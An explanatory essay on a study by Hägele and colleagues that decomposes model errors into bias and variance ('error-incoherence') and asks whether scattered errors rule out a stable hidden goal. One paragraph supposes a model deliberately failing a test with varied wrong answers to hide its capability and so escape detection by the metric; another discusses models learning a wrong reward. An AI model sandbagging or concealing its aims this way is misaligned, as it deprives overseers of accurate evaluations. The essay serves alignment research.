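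Some of the variation also depends on the decoding rule. The researchers sampled from Qwen3 at a temperature of 0.6, and greedy decoding would have removed the variation between runs of the same prompt. Similarly, Shkolnikov asked models yes-or-no questions about a log in the prompt. The sampling settings left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one in five sampled answers was false, including some where the model gave the true answer the higher probability.

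A model can have a low branching factor and high error-incoherence. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and only one is uncertain, with two equally likely options. One option leads to a method that gives the right answer, and the other to a method that gives a wrong one. The average entropy per token is 1/200 of a bit, so the branching factor is about 1.003, but the model is wrong half the time and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

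### Does scattered error mean there is no goal?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced models fail at complex tasks, their failures are likely to be inconsistent and not to reflect any stable goal. They therefore expect future accidents to resemble industrial accidents more than the actions of a system with the wrong aim. The first half of the conclusion follows from their results more easily than the second.

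An agent with a fixed goal can get different results from run to run because it is unsure how to reach that goal. Suppose a coding agent always tries to make a program pass its tests but can't tell which of several repairs is right, so it picks one. All the tests pass in 80% of runs and none pass in the rest. The squared bias for each test is 0.2² = 0.04 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so error-incoherence is 0.8. For any single task that either fully succeeds or fully fails, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so an agent that reached its goal 99% of the time would score 0.99.

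This arithmetic doesn't explain the finding about length, because the long and short responses were about equally accurate. It may explain part of the rise with model size on hard questions, where larger models were right more often. The score doesn't show whether an agent has no aim or has one and sometimes fails to achieve it.

In one of their own experiments, the researchers trained small Transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a function. Every training example served that one objective. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but variance made up a growing share of their remaining error. The researchers conclude that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of steps reliably. Here too, scattered errors were compatible with a correctly learned objective.

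A wrong aim could also produce scattered answers. A model trying to appear less capable by failing a test might choose a different wrong option each time. It would match the second row of the table, with an error-incoherence of 0.33, even though it pursued its aim perfectly. The researchers measure bias from the answer they wanted, so the calculation detects a hidden aim only if that aim leads to the same wrong answer each time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a well-defined target and that finding hidden goals is a separate problem.

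They also divide bias into two parts. One is the difference between what the model does on average and what training rewarded, and the other is the difference between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the right answer was clear. If the reward is wrong, they expect this part to dominate as models become more capable, because every other source of error shrinks. A model that had perfectly learned the wrong reward would make the same mistake every time if that reward favoured a single wrong answer, but its mistakes could vary if several wrong answers earned the same reward.
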